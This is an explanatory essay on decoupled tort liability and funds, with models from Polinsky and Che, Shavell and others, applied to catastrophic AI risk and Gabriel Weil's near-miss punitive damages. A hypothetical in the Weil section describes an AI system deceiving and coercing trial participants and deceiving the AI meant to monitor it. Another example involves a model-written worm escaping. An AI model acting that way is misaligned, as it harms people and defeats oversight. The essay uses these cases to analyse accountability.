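# Liability for catastrophic harm when the defendant pays a fund instead of the victims

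## What it means to pay a fund instead of the victim

A plaintiff who wins an injury lawsuit normally receives exactly what the defendant pays, apart from legal fees. Under decoupled liability, the two amounts differ. If the plaintiff receives less than the defendant pays, the rest goes to the state or to a compensation fund, a public or industry pool that pays for victims, prevention or repair. If the plaintiff receives more, the state makes up the difference. *Decoupling Liability* (Polinsky and Che, 1991) worked out the economics of such rules and noted that several American states already applied one to certain awards. The subject matters most for harm on a scale that ordinary lawsuits handle badly, such as a reactor accident or the kind of disaster that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause.

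### Two jobs for one payment

A tort is an act, or a failure to act, that harms someone in a way for which the law offers a remedy. For example, a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg commits a tort. In most tort cases, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, meaning that it took less than reasonable care. For a few especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, courts apply strict liability, and the defendant must pay for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was.

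Damages are money a court orders the defendant to pay. Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's loss. *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, gives the example of a defendant who negligently causes $3,000 of property damage and may owe the owner $3,000. In exceptional cases, courts add punitive damages to punish egregious conduct. Besides punishment, the briefing identifies two purposes of tort law, compensating victims and deterring harm. The same payment usually serves both purposes, so they are easy to confuse.

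Suppose a chemical firm owns a tank that has a 2 percent chance each year of bursting and doing $1 million of damage to the neighbors. A better valve costs $6,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1 percent. The valve is worth having because it prevents $10,000 of expected damage a year (1 percent of $1 million). If the firm must pay $1 million after a burst, it will buy the valve, which reduces its expected liability by the same $10,000. The firm has this incentive whether it must pay the neighbors, the state treasury or a cleanup fund.

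Now suppose the neighbors still recover their full $1 million loss, but a statute caps the firm's share at $300,000 and taxpayers pay the rest. The valve then saves the firm only $3,000 a year, so the firm has no financial reason to buy it.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives the general reasoning. Let *x* be what the injurer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that care, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. An injurer under strict liability who must pay damages of *d* will choose the level that minimizes *x + p(x)d*. The two levels are the same when *d = h*, whether the injurer pays the victim or a fund.

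The right amount to compensate a victim's family is sometimes the wrong amount to deter the injurer. Shavell observes that the death of a child, though a terrible loss, does not usually leave the parents needing more money, and that people would not sensibly buy insurance against the grief itself. Courts tend to base damages for a death on lost future earnings, so awards for children and the elderly are low. Those awards may be defensible as insurance, but they are far too low for deterrence. Shavell proposes that the injurer pay the victim's family for the financial loss and pay the state a fine for the rest of the harm.

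Who gets the money does matter indirectly, because somebody has to bring the suit. If the neighbors could keep only a tenth of the award, and a lawsuit would cost them more than that, they would not sue, and the firm would expect to pay nothing. Polinsky and Che's model centers on this effect. A smaller award for the plaintiff leads to fewer suits, and so to less care by the defendant, unless the defendant's payment is raised to offset the change.

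Economists also disagree about how compensation affects victims' own precautions. A victim who expects full compensation under strict liability has no financial reason to be careful. Shavell notes that if injurers paid the state for the harm they caused and victims bore their own losses, both sides would choose the right precautions and the right amount of risky activity. The economist D'Antoni disputes the usual view that compensation is dispensable. He points to "alternative care" cases, in which either side could prevent the accident alone and it would be wasteful for both to try. When the injurer can prevent it more cheaply, he argues, an efficient result requires compensating the victim as well as charging the injurer. One possible reason is that a victim who expects no compensation may take the more expensive precaution himself. The objection limits the claim that only the defendant's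 payment matters, but it applies most where victims can protect themselves, and people in the path of a large industrial or technological disaster mostly cannot.

### Where the ordinary lawsuit breaks down

The defendant may run out of money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer who has assets of $30,000 and faces a possible liability of $100,000. He will treat it as a liability of $30,000, because he can lose no more than he has. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Some reserve the term for people with no assets, but Shavell applies it to anyone who cannot pay everything he owes, which can include a large corporation.

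The injurer's assets *y* replace the harm *h*, so he chooses care to minimize *x + p(x)y*. If the chemical firm is worth only $300,000, it faces the same incentive as under the statutory cap and does not buy the valve. Shavell shows that a judgment-proof party takes too little care, and that under strict liability a party with few enough assets takes none. He also shows that such a party enters dangerous lines of business that it would avoid if it had to bear the full expected loss. Liability insurance does not necessarily fix this, because the party has less reason to buy it. Seven-tenths of the premium for $100,000 of cover would go toward losses that the man with $30,000 would never have paid.

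The problem is milder under a negligence rule. A party that takes the required care is not liable, so it may find complying worthwhile even if its assets fall somewhat short of the harm. But when its assets are small enough relative to the harm, as they are by definition in a catastrophe, it no longer has enough incentive to comply.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) concludes that tort law cannot give a company building the most capable AI systems a financial reason to avoid harms whose damages would exceed what the company is worth. Noema's essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* takes the case of an AI system that kills a million people. Any compensatory award would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial stake in whether the toll went higher. Paying a fund instead of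 the victims does not change this, because a firm with $300,000 can lose no more than that, whoever collects it.

A different problem arises when harm is spread across so many victims that none loses enough to justify suing. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during testing. The worm escapes and damages property on millions of machines worldwide. The total loss could be enormous even though each owner loses less than a lawsuit would cost. Shavell's 2005 survey uses a numerical example to show how this weakens deterrence. An accident that causes harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer takes a precaution, which costs 1 and reduces the probability to 1 in 100. Suing would cost the victim 200. No victim will spend 200 to recover 100, so the injurer doesn't take the precaution and society bears a loss of 100.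 If victims did sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the expected total cost, including lawsuits, would be about 4.

Even victims with larger losses may not get to court. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password was stolen with the help of an AI system might never learn that AI was involved. Victims in many jurisdictions also face many sets of rules. Litigation is expensive too. Shavell cites estimates that its administrative cost is a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, and he expects that where pollution continually affects millions of people, even class actions would probably cost more than the alternatives. In these cases, unlike those where the defendant is insolvent, a fund can help with deterrence, because one claimant acting for the fund could collect what millions of individuals would never find worth pursuing.

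The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. Replying to an online commenter who proposed joint and several liability, under which each of several wrongdoers is liable for the whole loss, Weil said it does little good if no one is left alive to sue or be sued, or if the legal system has stopped working. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he uses the term "uninsurable risks" for risks of harm so large that a compensatory award could not be enforced in practice. The term covers both extinction and less extreme harms for which no defendant or insurer could pay the damages.

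Whether those scenarios account for most of the expected harm depends on how likely they are, and people who study AI disagree about that. The legal difficulty exists either way, because a payment due only after such a catastrophe will never be collected, so a developer has no reason to fear it. To deter such conduct, the law has to collect earlier, for example through a levy on dangerous activity or, as Weil proposes, through punitive damages after a near miss, an event that did limited harm but came from conduct that risked far worse. Compensation cannot be the only purpose of the money, since much of the harm that justifies the charge has not happened to anyone.

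### Four routes for the money

Laws that separate the defendant's payment from the victim's compensation move the money in one of four ways:

- **Shared award.** The plaintiff sues and wins as usual, and a fund takes part of the award. In Iowa, as Polinsky and Che reported in 1991, plaintiffs in specified circumstances kept 25 percent of their punitive damages and the rest went to a Civil Reparations Trust Fund. A law of this type is a split-recovery statute.
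- **Earmarked penalty.** A regulator or prosecutor obtains a penalty, and a statute directs the money to a fund with a set purpose, as happens with most US federal criminal fines, which go to the Crime Victims Fund.
- **Industry levy.** Firms in a risky business pay into a fund that compensates victims. New Jersey, in Shavell's 1986 account, had motor insurers contribute to a fund for crash victims who could not collect what a driver owed them.
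- **Payment first, recovery later.** A fund pays the victims and then pursues the party responsible for reimbursement, a right that lawyers call subrogation. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can do this when the party behind a spill does not pay.

The routes differ in how closely they tie a firm's payment to what that firm did. The tie is closest when the plaintiff and the fund share an award. The defendant pays because a court has found it liable for a particular harm, and diverting part of the money afterward doesn't change how much it pays. The weakness of this route is that plaintiffs have less reason to sue when they keep only part of the award.

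An earmarked penalty also depends on the defendant's own conduct, though it is usually tied more closely to the breach of a rule than to the size of the harm. That can be an advantage for catastrophic risk, because a penalty can become due before anyone is hurt. But officials must know which precautions to demand. Strict liability requires less information. As Shavell explains, a court applying it needs to measure only the harm, while a regulator must also weigh the cost and effect of precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect regulators to know much less than the AI companies they oversee. They see penalties and damages as complements, since a company that faces both has more to lose by breaking a safety rule.

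A flat industry levy breaks the link between what a firm pays and the harm it is expected to cause. If every tank owner is charged $10,000 a year, the chemical firm owes $10,000 with or without the new valve. The charge may drive a few owners out of the business, which reduces the number of tanks, but it gives those who remain no reason to make their tanks safer. A levy can restore the link if each firm's rate depends on its own expected harm. The firm would then owe $20,000 a year with the old valve and $10,000 with the new one, so it would spend the $6,000 on the new valve.

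A levy on expected harm works even for a judgment-proof firm, and Shavell lists it among the remedies for that problem. In his example, a release of pollution has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. A firm with $100,000 could pay a $10,000 tax on the expected harm, though it could cover only a tenth of the harm itself. A levy can therefore charge a firm for the full expected harm even when the firm could not pay full damages, provided that whoever sets the rate can estimate the risk and observe the firm's precautions. That is realistic for a familiar hazard with a long accident record. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers could do it for catastrophic AI risks, whose magnitude is deeply uncertain, and an agency setting a levy would need much the same estimate.

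When a fund pays first, the link between the harm a firm causes and what it pays depends on whether the fund later recovers the money from the firm. If the fund recovers everything, the firm pays as much as it would have after a successful lawsuit, and the victims are paid sooner. If the fund seldom pursues anyone, firms have little more reason to take care than they would under a flat levy. If the firm cannot pay, the judgment-proof problem remains. For example, if a tank bursts and the fund pays the neighbors $1 million, but the firm owns only $300,000, the fund can recover at most that amount. The other $700,000 falls on whoever finances the fund, who may be careful competitors or taxpayers.

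## Setting what the defendant pays and what the plaintiff receives

When the law separates what the defendant pays from what the plaintiff receives, Polinsky and Che recommend that the defendant pay as much as possible and the plaintiff receive only enough to prompt the suits worth bringing. This reduces litigation costs, because an injurer who faces a few suits for large sums will take the same care as one who faces many suits for smaller sums. Later economists have found conditions under which this advice fails. Even in Polinsky and Che's own model, the plaintiff may have to receive more than the defendant pays when the harm is very large.

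### The 1991 model

An injurer spends *c* on care. An accident then happens with probability *p(c)*, which falls as *c* rises, but by less with each extra dollar. The accident harms one of many possible victims, who loses *L*. If she sues, she spends *a* on the trial and receives an award *x*, while the injurer pays *y* and spends *b* on his defense. (Shavell's formulas used *x* for care and *y* for the injurer's assets. Here both are amounts that a court orders.) For simplicity, Polinsky and Che assume that a victim who sues always wins.

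The cost *a* varies from one victim to another, because some have cheaper lawyers or more time to spare. A victim sues only if *a* is less than *x*. Let *F(x)* be the proportion of victims for whom that is true. It is also the probability that an accident leads to a lawsuit, so the injurer chooses care to minimize

*c + p(c)F(x)(y + b)*

The total cost to society leaves out *x* and *y*, which only move money from one party to another. What remains is

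*c + p(c)(L + T(x))*

where *T(x)* is what the two sides together expect to spend on litigation after an accident. It equals *∫₀ˣ a f(a) da + F(x)b*, with *f(a)* the density of victims' costs. A higher award increases *T(x)* because it persuades more victims to sue.

The payment *y* has some ceiling *m*, perhaps because the injurer's wealth is limited or because a larger payment would seem unfair. Polinsky and Che prove by contradiction that the best payment is *m* itself. Suppose the best rule had a payment *y₀* below *m* and an award *x₀*. Raise the payment to *m* and lower the award to the level *x₁* at which

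*F(x₁)(m + b) = F(x₀)(y₀ + b)*

The injurer expects to lose the same amount per accident as before, so he takes the same care, and the probability of an accident and the harm it does are unchanged. But *x₁* is lower than *x₀*, so fewer victims sue and *T(x)* falls. The new rule costs society less, so the old one was not the best. The same argument applies to any rule with a payment below the ceiling, including the ordinary rule under which *x* and *y* are equal.

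Suppose that victims' costs of suing are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that a trial costs the defendant 10. Under the ordinary rule, the defendant pays the plaintiff 40. The 40 percent of victims whose costs are below 40 will sue, so the defendant expects to lose 0.4 × (40 + 10) = 20 per accident. Plaintiffs spend 20 each on average, so the expected litigation costs per accident are 0.4 × 20 = 8 for the victim and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the defendant.

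If the payment rises to 90 and the award falls to 20, only 20 percent of victims sue, and the injurer still expects to lose 20, which is 0.2 × (90 + 10).

| Expected amount per accident | Pays 40, receives 40 | Pays 90, receives 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Injurer's total loss | 20 | 20 |
| Litigation costs, both sides | 12 | 4 |
| Victims' gross receipts | 16 | 4 |
| Victims' receipts after legal costs | 8 | 2 |
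| Fund's receipts | 0 | 14 |

The injurer takes as much care as before, and society saves 8 per accident in litigation costs. But the victims' net receipts fall by 6, and four out of five victims get nothing from a court. The change still counts as an improvement in the model because the measure of welfare ignores who ends up with the money. A legislature that cares about who gets the money could have the fund pass its 14 on to victims whether or not they sued. If that cost nothing to administer, victims as a group would have 16 after legal costs, twice what they had under the ordinary rule.

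The saving depends on changing both what the defendant pays and what the plaintiff receives together. A split-recovery statute changes only what the plaintiff receives if it takes part of the award and leaves the defendant's payment the same.

Polinsky and Che acknowledge that their reasoning parallels the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that catching few offenders and fining them heavily can deter as well as catching many and fining them lightly. Critics of Becker objected that real fines rarely approach an offender's whole wealth, and the same objection applies here. One reason to set the payment below the injurer's whole wealth is that many injurers are averse to risk. Bearing a small chance of ruin makes them worse off, and a lower payment that falls due more often reduces that burden.

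The argument for fewer suits and larger payments by defendants also applies under a negligence rule. Injurers are unsure what the standard of care is, and courts make mistakes about whether someone met it, so some victims sue. Without this uncertainty and error, every injurer would comply if the law demanded the right level of care and the penalty for falling short were high enough. No victim would then have a case, and there would be nothing to decouple. The argument also holds when the parties can settle out of court, although settlements create other difficulties.

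### When the award should exceed the payment

Once the payment has reached its ceiling, only the award remains to be set. A higher award leads more victims to sue, which leads the injurer to take more care. The benefit is fewer accidents, each of which costs society *L + T(x)*. The drawbacks are the injurer's extra spending on care and the cost of the extra suits. The last victim whom the award persuades to sue has costs just equal to *x*, so her suit costs the two sides *x + b*.

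Only the benefit of a higher award depends on the size of the harm, *L*, so the best award rises with *L*. When the harm is close to zero, so is the best award, because no amount of litigation is worth its cost. When the harm is very large, stronger incentives are very valuable, but the defendant's payment can't go any higher. The only way to make the injurer more careful is then to raise the award so that more victims sue. Polinsky and Che show that, for a large enough harm, the best award exceeds the defendant's payment. The state should then add to what the plaintiff gets instead of taking a share.

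In the earlier example, with the payment set at its ceiling of 90, the injurer's expected loss per accident equals the award, up to 100. Suppose a safety system costs 38 and cuts the chance of an accident from 50 percent to 10 percent. The injurer will buy it only if 40 percent of the award is at least 38, so the award must be at least 95. If an accident does 50 of harm, the best award is zero, because the expected harm without the system is only 25, less than the system costs. If an accident does 1,000 of harm, an award of 95 lowers the total social cost from 500 to about 143. Since the injurer can pay only 90, the state must fund the remaining 5 of each award.

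The subsidy only increases the number of suits. In the example, every victim sues once the award reaches 100, so raising it further has no effect. The injurer's expected loss per accident never exceeds 100 (his ceiling of 90 plus his trial costs), whether the harm is 1,000 or 1 million. Subsidizing plaintiffs therefore makes the injurer more likely to lose what he has, but it doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem.

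The best award also depends on how much a suit can cost. The basic model puts no upper limit on victims' legal costs. If there is a limit, the best award for a very large harm approaches it but does not exceed it. If no suit in the example had cost more than 80, an award of 80 would have led every victim to sue, and the fund could have kept the other 10 of the defendant's payment. The award should exceed the payment only if suing can cost a victim more than the defendant is able to pay her.

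That would be unusual in a suit by one badly injured person against a large company. If she lost $10 million and her lawyers would cost at most $500,000, the fund could take most of the award and, on this model, she would still sue. It could easily happen when many people each suffer a small loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of an escaped computer worm. If such a worm damaged a million computers, a company worth $1 billion could pay each owner no more than $1,000. If proving where the worm came from cost an individual owner $5,000, only a subsidized award would make the suit worthwhile. A fund that took a cut of each award would discourage suits further.

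Polinsky and Che warn that subsidies also invite fraud, because when the plaintiff receives more than the defendant pays, people can gain by claiming accidents that never happened. If the defendant paid $1 million and the plaintiff received $3 million, two people could stage an accident, have one sue the other, and share $2 million of public money minus their legal costs. Criminal penalties may deter this. If they do not, Polinsky and Che accept that the state may have to narrow the gap between the two amounts. Faking a reactor accident or a worldwide computer failure would be hard, but falsely claiming to be a victim of a real one would be much easier.

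### When higher stakes make trials more expensive

Polinsky and Che unrealistically assume that a party spends the same amount on a trial however much is at stake. In a 1998 study of civil cases that took at least nine months to close, James Kakalik and colleagues found that lawyers worked over two and a half times as many hours on the median case with more than $500,000 at stake as on the median smaller case. The mean was almost four times as high.

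Kahan and Tuckman (1995), in *Special Levies on Punitive Damages*, let litigation spending vary in a model of split-recovery statutes. A plaintiff who will keep less of the award spends less trying to win it, so if the case goes to trial, the defendant can expect to pay less. This supports the original argument, since cutting the award saves money on the suits that victims still bring as well as on those they drop. But the defendant's payment must also rise further to restore the lost deterrence.

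Giving the state a share of the plaintiff's award could make settlement more or less likely. Some levies change nothing when a lawyer's interests differ from the client's. For example, a lawyer who controls the spending and takes a percentage of the full award has no reason to spend less if the state's share comes entirely out of the client's part.

Choi and Sanchirico (2004), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, point out that Kahan and Tuckman considered only the cut in the award. Decoupling also raises the payment, and a defendant with more to lose spends more on its defense. Each suit then costs more, and the prospect of a stronger defense discourages some victims from suing. Decoupling may still reduce the number of suits, but it does not necessarily reduce the total cost of litigation.

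Their main argument compares the deterrence from an extra dollar of payment with that from an extra dollar of award. If the defendant has a 50 percent chance of losing, each extra dollar of payment adds 50 cents to its expected loss, whatever the stakes. The defendant also spends more on lawyers, but this barely changes the figure. It was already spending up to the point where another dollar on its defense would save just one dollar in expected damages, so the added cost and the saving nearly cancel.

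When the plaintiff's award is cut, she prepares her case less thoroughly, and the defendant becomes less likely to lose. A fall of one percentage point in the chance of losing is worth 50 cents to a defendant that stands to lose $50, and $50,000 to one that stands to lose $5 million. In a large case, then, even a small cut in the award can remove a lot of deterrence, and restoring it takes a large increase in what the defendant pays. That increase leads the defendant to spend more on its defense, and the extra spending may be greater than what the plaintiff saves by preparing less.

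Let *q* be the defendant's chance of losing, and let *s* be the extra amount it spends on its defense when the payment *y* rises by a dollar. Raising the payment enough to add one dollar to the defendant's expected loss then costs *s/q* in extra litigation. Raising the award *x* instead leads the plaintiff to spend more. She spends until her last dollar adds one dollar to her expected award, so that dollar raises her chance of winning by *1/x* and the defendant's expected loss by *y/x*. Adding one dollar to the defendant's expected loss this way therefore costs *x/y* in extra litigation.

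If deterrence costs $1 per unit through the award and $2 through the payment, the state can save a dollar by lowering the payment a little and raising the award to compensate. The two costs are equal at the best combination. In Choi and Sanchirico's model, *s* keeps growing as the payment rises, because each additional piece of evidence is harder to find. For a rich enough defendant and a large enough payment, *s/q* exceeds 1. An award smaller than the payment then cannot be best, because *x/y* would be less than 1.

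This reversal has a different cause from the one in Polinsky and Che's model, where the award exceeds the payment only because the defendant has no more money to take. Choi and Sanchirico observe that damages rarely take all of a defendant's wealth, and their result can apply to a defendant that still has plenty left. They also find that contingency fees strengthen this result. A lawyer who bears the whole cost of the case and receives a third of the award spends less than the client would like, so raising the award by a dollar increases deterrence at a third of the usual cost.

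Choi and Sanchirico's 2002 working paper includes computer simulations of a case in which evidence costs the two sides the same and the plaintiff's award may not exceed the defendant's payment. When only a little deterrence was needed, the best award was below the payment. Above a certain level of deterrence, the best award equaled the payment, and each side won half the time. Making evidence twice as expensive for the defendant widened the range of deterrence levels at which a smaller award was better.

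The effect of jury error is less clear. The working paper proves its main result for juries that are sufficiently prone to error, because with an accurate jury each side's best strategy depends heavily on the other's and almost any outcome is possible. Yet in the simulations, when juries were more error-prone, deterrence had to be higher before the best award equaled the payment. Choi and Sanchirico explain that their theorem describes an extreme case and does not imply that each increase in error strengthens the argument for full awards. Unpredictable juries are therefore not in themselves a reason for a drafter to leave plaintiffs the whole payment.

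How often the reversal would occur depends on how fast defense spending grows. The formulas imply that the best ratio of award to payment is *s/q*. If the odds are even and the defendant spends 5 cents more on its defense for each extra dollar at stake, the plaintiff should receive a tenth of the payment. She should receive all of it only if the defendant spends an extra 50 cents per dollar. With the cost curves in the simulations, that happens only when the total defense bill is a quarter of the amount at stake, or $1 billion in a $4 billion case. With a one-third contingency fee and the same odds, 17 cents per dollar would be enough. Kakalik's figures show that lawyers work longer on bigger cases, but not that their hours grow as fast as the stakes. Choi and Sanchirico have shown that decoupling can raise litigation costs, but the threshold looks too high to assume that it usually would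 in the largest cases.

### Effects before anyone sues

A smaller award can also change what people do before an accident. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2013), in *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria*, develop the objection about "alternative care", where either side could prevent the accident alone. In their basic example, the injurer can prevent a fatal accident for 20, and the victim can prevent it for 40. The injurer would owe the victim's heirs 100, which gives him a reason to spend the 20. The victim has an even stronger reason to be careful, because no payment to her heirs compensates her for her own death. If the injurer expects her to spend the 40, he can save his 20, but if each relies on the other, nobody takes care and the victim dies.

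Adequate compensation, where possible, removes the problem. If the victim's loss were 100 and she expected to recover more than 60, she would not spend 40 on precautions to avoid a remaining loss of less than 40. Knowing this, the injurer would spend the 20 on precautions.

D'Antoni and Tabbach apply the same reasoning to decoupling. Suppose an accident that does 200 of harm is certain if no one takes care, but has only a 20 percent chance of happening if someone does. Care costs the injurer 60 and the victim 80. Half of the victims would have to spend 50 to sue, and the others could sue for nothing. With full compensation of 200, the injurer takes care, and the total cost is 105, made up of 60 for care, 40 for the remaining accidents and 5 for lawsuits.

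If the award is instead 50 and the payment 400, only the victims who can sue at no cost will do so, and the injurer still expects to pay 200 per accident. If he takes care, the total cost falls to 100, as Polinsky and Che would predict. But a second outcome is now possible. If victims expect him to take no care, they will all spend 80 on protecting themselves, because the award would cover at most a quarter of their loss. He then has no reason to spend 60 on care, and the total cost is 120. Compared with the ordinary rule, decoupling saves 5 in the first outcome and loses 15 in the second, so in this example it lowers the expected cost only if the chance of the second outcome is below 25 percent.

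D'Antoni and Tabbach also find that a higher payment makes the good outcome more likely, even if victims get no more. When injurers and victims are still learning what to expect of each other, a larger penalty leads more injurers to be careful, and victims gradually stop taking expensive precautions. Decoupling therefore has opposing effects, since raising the payment makes the good outcome more likely and cutting the award makes it less likely. Once a population has settled into the bad outcome, compensating victims gets it out but a larger payment does not. The compensation need not come from the defendant, and D'Antoni and Tabbach note that it could come from insurance or a fund that victims could count on. Among the harms discussed so far, the objection applies most to the computer worm, because owners can install their own defenses.

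Garoupa and Sanchirico (2010), in *Decoupling as Transactions Tax*, identify a different problem that arises when the injurer and the victim do business with each other. If the state takes more from losing defendants than it gives to winning plaintiffs, it is in effect taxing the transaction that led to the lawsuit. In the earlier example, the fund gains 14 per accident. If one sale in ten leads to an accident, the buyer and seller together can expect to lose 1.4 to the fund on every sale. They will give up any sale whose benefit to society is less than 1.4, even though it would have been worth making. The problem does not arise between strangers, such as a chemical plant and its neighbors, who have no transaction to tax. It could matter for claims by an AI developer's own customers.

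### Choosing the amounts with limited information

Polinsky and Che concede that, to set the two amounts exactly, a government agency would have to estimate how the award affects victims' decisions to sue, how the threat of suits affects the injurer's care, and how that care changes total costs. It would also need to predict which suits would settle. But they argue that rough estimates would do, and that an agency would need essentially the same information to choose the best single amount under the ordinary rule. As a rule of thumb, they suggest awarding plaintiffs a fraction of the defendant's payment when losses are low and a multiple of it when losses are high.

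For catastrophes, that rule needs refining. The worm and a $10 million injury can need opposite treatment even if the worm does far more damage in total. Rather than rely on the size of the loss alone, a drafter would do better to compare what it costs a victim to sue with what the defendant could pay her. If suing costs little relative to that payment, the fund can take a large share, provided it leaves the plaintiff enough to pursue the case properly. If suing costs a lot relative to it, the fund should take nothing, and the state may need to add to the award or let one claimant sue for many.

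Choi and Sanchirico suggest another way to control the number of suits, a filing fee that the plaintiff owes whether she wins or loses. The fee discourages weak suits without giving those who do sue a reason to spend less on winning. Existing filing fees are usually too small to have much effect. Paying people to file would not work, because anyone could submit a hasty complaint, collect the money and drop the case. A subsidy for plaintiffs therefore has to depend on winning, so the court must be able to tell a real injury from an invented one.

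## Pricing a catastrophe that did not happen

The economic models described so far take the size of the harm as given. Under Weil's proposal for near misses, a court would have to put a price on a harm that has not occurred. On top of compensatory damages, the developer would pay punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the uninsurable catastrophe it had risked.

### Weil's formula

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It also deceives a second, less capable AI system that the company trusts to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

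Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Weil would have the defendant pay this amount in punitive damages, or $20 million for each plaintiff.

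The plaintiffs in a real case might have different injuries, some of them more closely connected to the catastrophic risk than others. In a post for AI safety researchers, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

- *S* is the amount of punitive damages for one plaintiff.
- *N* is the total uninsurable harm to be expected from the defendant's conduct. It is the probability of each possible catastrophe times the harm it would do, added up over all of them.
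- *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total compensable harm to be expected from the defendant's conduct, so *CP/CT* is the plaintiff's share of it.
- *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, *EP* is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. Economists call such a ratio an elasticity.
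- *EA* is the average of this elasticity over all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial, *N* is $2 billion and each plaintiff suffered a hundredth of the compensable harm. If all the injuries happened the same way, *EP/EA* is 1 and each plaintiff receives $20 million. Suppose instead that the system's deception injured 50 of the plaintiffs and an ordinary dosing error injured the other 50. If the elasticity is 0.9 for the deception and 0.1 for the dosing error, the average is 0.5. Each deceived plaintiff would then receive $36 million and each of the others $4 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it goes to the people whose injuries reveal the dangerous fault.

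A drafter must also decide which harms are large enough to count toward *N*. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said he understood that current insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion, although his paper had used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and let developers raise it. If a developer showed that it could buy $100 billion of insurance, compensatory damages would cover harms up to that amount, and punitive damages would cover only the risk of larger harms.

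### The windfall and the safety fund

Each participant in the trial lost $100,000 and would receive $20 million on top of full compensation. The size of this windfall has little to do with the plaintiffs, because the $2 billion represents a danger to everyone. If the trial had injured ten people instead of 100, the total would be the same and each would receive $200 million.

Polinsky and Che's reasoning suggests that plaintiffs should keep only enough to make them sue and prepare their case properly. Weil lists "diverting a portion of punitive damages into an AI safety fund" among the changes that would need legislation. If a statute diverted 75 percent, the share Iowa took in 1991, the fund would receive $1.5 billion and each plaintiff would keep $5 million. The defendant would still pay $2 billion, so it would have the same incentive to take care as long as the plaintiffs were as likely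 to sue and to win.

A much larger diversion would put that at risk. If 75 percent is diverted and the plaintiffs win, they would share $500 million in punitive damages, and lawyers working for a third of it would get about $167 million. At 99 percent, the plaintiffs would share $20 million and their lawyers would get less than $7 million. For that fee, the lawyers would have to prove the probability of a catastrophe against a company with $2 billion to lose. Choi and Sanchirico found that cutting the award damages deterrence most in this type of case.

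The fund could also pay for safety research. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, points out that this research is a public good, because other companies can use one company's findings without paying for them. Developers will therefore do too little of it even if they must pay for all the harm they cause. But near-miss awards would be an erratic source of money. The fund might receive nothing for ten years and then $1.5 billion, and the fund would never receive anything if the threat of punitive damages worked perfectly.

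Weil first circulated the paper containing the proposal in January 2024. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites it as forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027 under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The main proposal seems to have survived the revisions, since Harvard Law School's announcement of Weil's February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes a framework of strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

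### When near misses are rare

Weil's stated goal is that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. The clinical-trial award meets that goal only if the near miss was certain to happen. Suppose instead that the system, when the company deployed it, had only a 10 percent chance of causing an injury that led to a lawsuit. An award of $2 billion then costs the company $200 million in expectation. To make the expected payment equal $2 billion, the award must be $20 billion.

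The formula produces that larger award only if *CT* means the *expected* compensable harm, which is how Weil defines it. With a 10 percent chance of $10 million in injuries, *CT* is $1 million, so each plaintiff's $100,000 is a tenth of it. Each then receives $200 million, for a total of $20 billion. But when Weil explains how a jury would find *CT*, he says it would estimate the compensable harm the system has *actually* done, since the company will presumably have withdrawn the system after the failure. On that reading, *CT* is $10 million and the total award is $2 billion, however unlikely the near miss was.

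| Chance of a near miss | Award if *CT* is actual harm | Expected payment | Award if *CT* is expected harm | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $200 million | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $2 billion | $20 million | $200 billion | $2 billion |

Actual harm is easier for a jury to measure, because the evidence is in front of it. To measure expected harm, the jury must estimate how likely both the near miss and the catastrophe were. But only expected harm gives the right incentive, so a statute adopting the formula should define *CT* as expected harm.

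The larger award is useful only if the company can pay it. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, *q* the probability of a near miss and *W* the most the company and its insurer can pay. The award has to be *pH/q*, and it can't exceed *W*. The largest catastrophe for which the law can charge in full is therefore

*H = (q/p) × W*

where *q/p* is the number of near misses to be expected for each catastrophe. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, makes the same point with two examples. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only ten, he thinks they are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks. With $10 billion of insurance and no other assets, the two limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion.

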